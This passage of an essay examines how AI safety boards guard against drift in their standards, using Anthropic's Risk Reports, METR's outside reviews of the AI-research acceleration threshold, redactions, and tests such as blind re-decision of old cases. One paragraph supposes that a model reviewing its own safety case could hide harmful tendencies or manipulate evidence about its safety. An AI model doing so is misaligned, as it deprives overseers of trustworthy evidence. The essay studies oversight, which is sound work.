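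These changes address only part of Leveson's criticism. A team that believes its system is safe may list only the doubts it can easily dismiss, and a shorter document can still be one-sided. A critic from outside the team is more likely to raise doubts that are hard to dismiss. OpenAI has adopted this idea by requiring a dissent report from a colleague on another team for each advanced training run.

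In experiments by psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, people who sincerely disagreed prompted more original thinking than people playing devil's advocate. The participants were students discussing invented problems, so the results may not apply to engineers whose job is to find faults. Still, they suggest choosing a critic who already has doubts, rather than assigning someone to object, and rewarding useful objections even if they delay a release.

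Anthropic also seeks criticism from its own staff. Its Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote a critique of the 2025 sabotage report. Under the current policy, employees look for weaknesses in each Risk Report before it goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final report, and staff can anonymously report suspected policy violations.

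The August report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the company's misalignment assessment. An AI reviewer is fast and may catch calculation errors that tired employees missed. But if the model had hidden harmful tendencies, its opinion on that question would be worth very little. In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges the broader problem that capable AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety.

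A critic might add a day or two to a quick review, or less if the critic starts while the product team is still writing its application. The critic can be useful without a veto, as long as the board has to answer the objections in writing.

### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

A critic inside the company may share its assumptions and depend on it for a salary. Outside reviewers are less likely to do either, so they may notice a gradual change that insiders have come to accept.

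METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are among the best evidence of what outside review can achieve. In May 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had based the argument partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because few people took part and the questions were too crude. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

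METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. It judged the risk to be very low because of later tests of the model and because there were no public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. This matters for precedent because a company could later cite the February verdict as correct and copy its weak method for a much riskier model.

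The August report led to a subtler disagreement. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at AI research doubling the pace of progress, and the company said publicly that the acceleration was "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company also admitted in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR thought that calling the factor about two would have been more informative.

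The public statement was literally accurate, but many readers would have assumed that the company had more room to spare. A precedent can mislead in the same way. If a board records only "below the limit", a factor of 1.2 and one of 1.97 get the same entry, and someone who later consults the file can't see how much margin was left. Recording the estimate, its uncertainty and its distance from the limit would fix this.

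In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it. The finding is therefore evidence that Anthropic understated how close its models were to the threshold, but much weaker evidence that they crossed it without the company recognizing it.

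METR published a broader study on the same day, estimating that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from the public version that the threshold had already been crossed (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and still did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold. The review may have influenced the decision, but the company had already told investors that it might meet the threshold soon.

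### What redactions hide

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. This makes METR's conclusions hard to check, but the researchers could still share their main conclusions about risk and disclose where the redactions mattered.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. This is a reasonable concern for safety as well as business, because publishing methods for faster AI research could speed up the trend METR was studying. But the company being reviewed also decided what the public could see. A second reviewer with access to the same evidence could check METR's reasoning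 without publishing the sensitive details.

Anthropic had even more control over an earlier review. When METR examined the misalignment section of the August report, the company could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, as they explain in the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). A veto is a problem even if unused, because the public might never learn about a review that a company blocked. The reviewers expected different terms for future reviews.

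Outside review is also slow. The August report covered models as of July 15, and METR's review of the section on automated research appeared on November 5, almost four months later. Anthropic released a new model within days. A review on this schedule can correct the record before the next report, but it comes too late to stop releases made before it appears.

The broader study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff a little over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 1,100 hours, about half of what the FDA devotes to a high-risk medical device. This is not excessive for a technology that might cause a catastrophe, but the study covered only one kind of risk at one company.

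### When outside review becomes compulsory

Anthropic chose to invite most of this scrutiny. Its policy requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model the company considers "highly capable", meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time.

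The first condition depends on Anthropic's own judgment of whether a model has crossed the threshold, so an overly optimistic judgment would also postpone the compulsory review that could correct it. The disagreement over the August report was about this judgment. It would be safer to require a review once a company's estimate comes within, say, a quarter of the threshold, or once the company can no longer confidently rule out having crossed it.

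Anthropic's November announcement that it had met its threshold was based on future models, and the company doesn't consider its newest released model to have crossed it. Read narrowly, the two conditions might therefore still not apply to a report on current models. But another part of the policy suggests that they do. Once the company meets the threshold, it plans to publish Risk Reports on its extra security and monitoring measures, subject to review by at least one disinterested outside expert. The company could remove the doubt by treating the announcement as a trigger for reviewing the whole report.

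When an outside review is required, the rules are fairly strong. Reviewers and their organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the company's board does and have 30 days to comment publicly. They also judge whether the redactions are justified. But by default they review the report at about the same time as the directors, so the directors may not have the outside opinion when they need it.

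The yearly outside check of Anthropic's procedures covers process rather than results, so the company could pass by publishing every report on time, even if it accepted weaker evidence in each one.

Anthropic argues that, in the long term, it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. Until governments set that up, it suggests that auditors or standards organizations could do some of the work voluntarily. An auditor checking whether standards have drifted would also need to see the company's past refusals, overruled objections and waivers.

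### Deciding old cases again

The most direct way to measure drift is to have reviewers decide a disguised old case again, as researchers could do with ethics boards.

In a similar test, reported in 1982, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 published articles to the same scientific journals under invented names. The journals recognized three of them and rejected eight of the other nine. This doesn't prove that the journals had raised their standards, because reviewers may have reacted to the invented authors' obscure institutions, and peer review is inconsistent anyway. An AI board that tests itself this way should change only what is necessary to disguise the case, and should measure how often its members disagree about the same file.

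The choice of cases matters even more, because a sample of past approvals alone can't reveal that a board has become more lenient. A more lenient board will approve some cases it once refused, but the only reversals possible in such a sample are from approval to refusal. The sample has to include refused applications, and ideally it is drawn at random from all past decisions.

With such a sample, random inconsistency should produce about as many reversals toward approval as toward refusal. Suppose the board changes its answer in six cases, and all six go from refusal to approval. By chance alone, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). The board would then need to ask why. Members might have learned that an old fear was exaggerated, or stopped taking it seriously.

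An AI company may have made too few major release decisions for this test, and employees would recognize a famous model from its scores. It could instead use smaller decisions, such as whether an alert is serious or whether a training run has enough monitoring. Recently hired staff could judge the cases. Reviewers could also rate the risk on a scale, which would reveal smaller shifts than a yes-or-no answer would.

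No AI company appears to have published such a test. Anthropic does something related in its Risk Reports, where it must explain how it decided to let staff use certain powerful models between reports and whether those decisions still look reasonable. But the people reviewing those decisions know what the company decided and whether anything went wrong, so they have reasons to defend the original choice.

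### Do the safeguards give back the time that precedent saved?

One objection to these safeguards is that boards rely on precedent because they are short of time. If every routine release needs a critic, an outside reviewer and a fresh examination, earlier approvals save the board little time.

This is a good argument against using every safeguard on every release, but some safeguards take far more time than others. The figures below are rough guesses for the invented AI board, which spent five weeks (25 working days) on its full review in April and three days on its quick one in October.

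| Safeguard | Extra time for the board | Use by AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Under an hour, or about a day if testers must rerun the old product | Anthropic for some filters; Anthropic and OpenAI for some danger levels |
| Limits on which approvals count | A few hours | Signatories of the EU Code, when they claim its exemption |
| Conditions under which approval lapses | Half a day | Signatories of the EU Code, in their reports to the regulator |
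| Assigned critic | One or two days, partly alongside other work | OpenAI for advanced training runs; a looser version at Anthropic |
| Full reassessment every third release | 22 days on each third release | Anthropic, every three to six months |
| Outside review | None if it runs in parallel, but months of reviewers' work | Anthropic, so far mostly by choice |
| Blind re-decision | A few days a year, separate from any release | No known example |

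If the first four together add two working days to each quick review, ten releases would take 50 days instead of 30. Full reviews of all ten would take 250 days, so the board would still keep about 91% of the time that precedent saves. If it also fully reassessed every third release, the total would be 110 days, and it would keep about 64%.

An AI board could also save time by publishing guidance for applicants, as the FDA did for some devices, and still use every safeguard in the table.

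The extra days are also few compared with the time it can take to fix a problem. In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress was unsatisfactory by January (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Six weeks is 30 working days, more than the four quickest safeguards would add to all ten releases combined. Those safeguards would not necessarily have prevented the delay, but a check that reveals a weakness early gives engineers more time to fix it before the planned release.

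The larger danger may be that members carry out quick and easy safeguards without thinking. A critic can write the same three objections every month, and a board can copy its lapse conditions from one file to the next. The board could test for this by occasionally planting a fault in a practice application and seeing whether anyone finds it.

A board with only a few hours to spare should start with the fixed baseline and the lapse conditions, since both mostly use information it already has. Neither will reveal a hazard that nobody has thought to look for. Where a wrong approval could kill thousands of people, that gap is a strong reason to also pay for regular full reassessments and outside review, even if they delay some releases.
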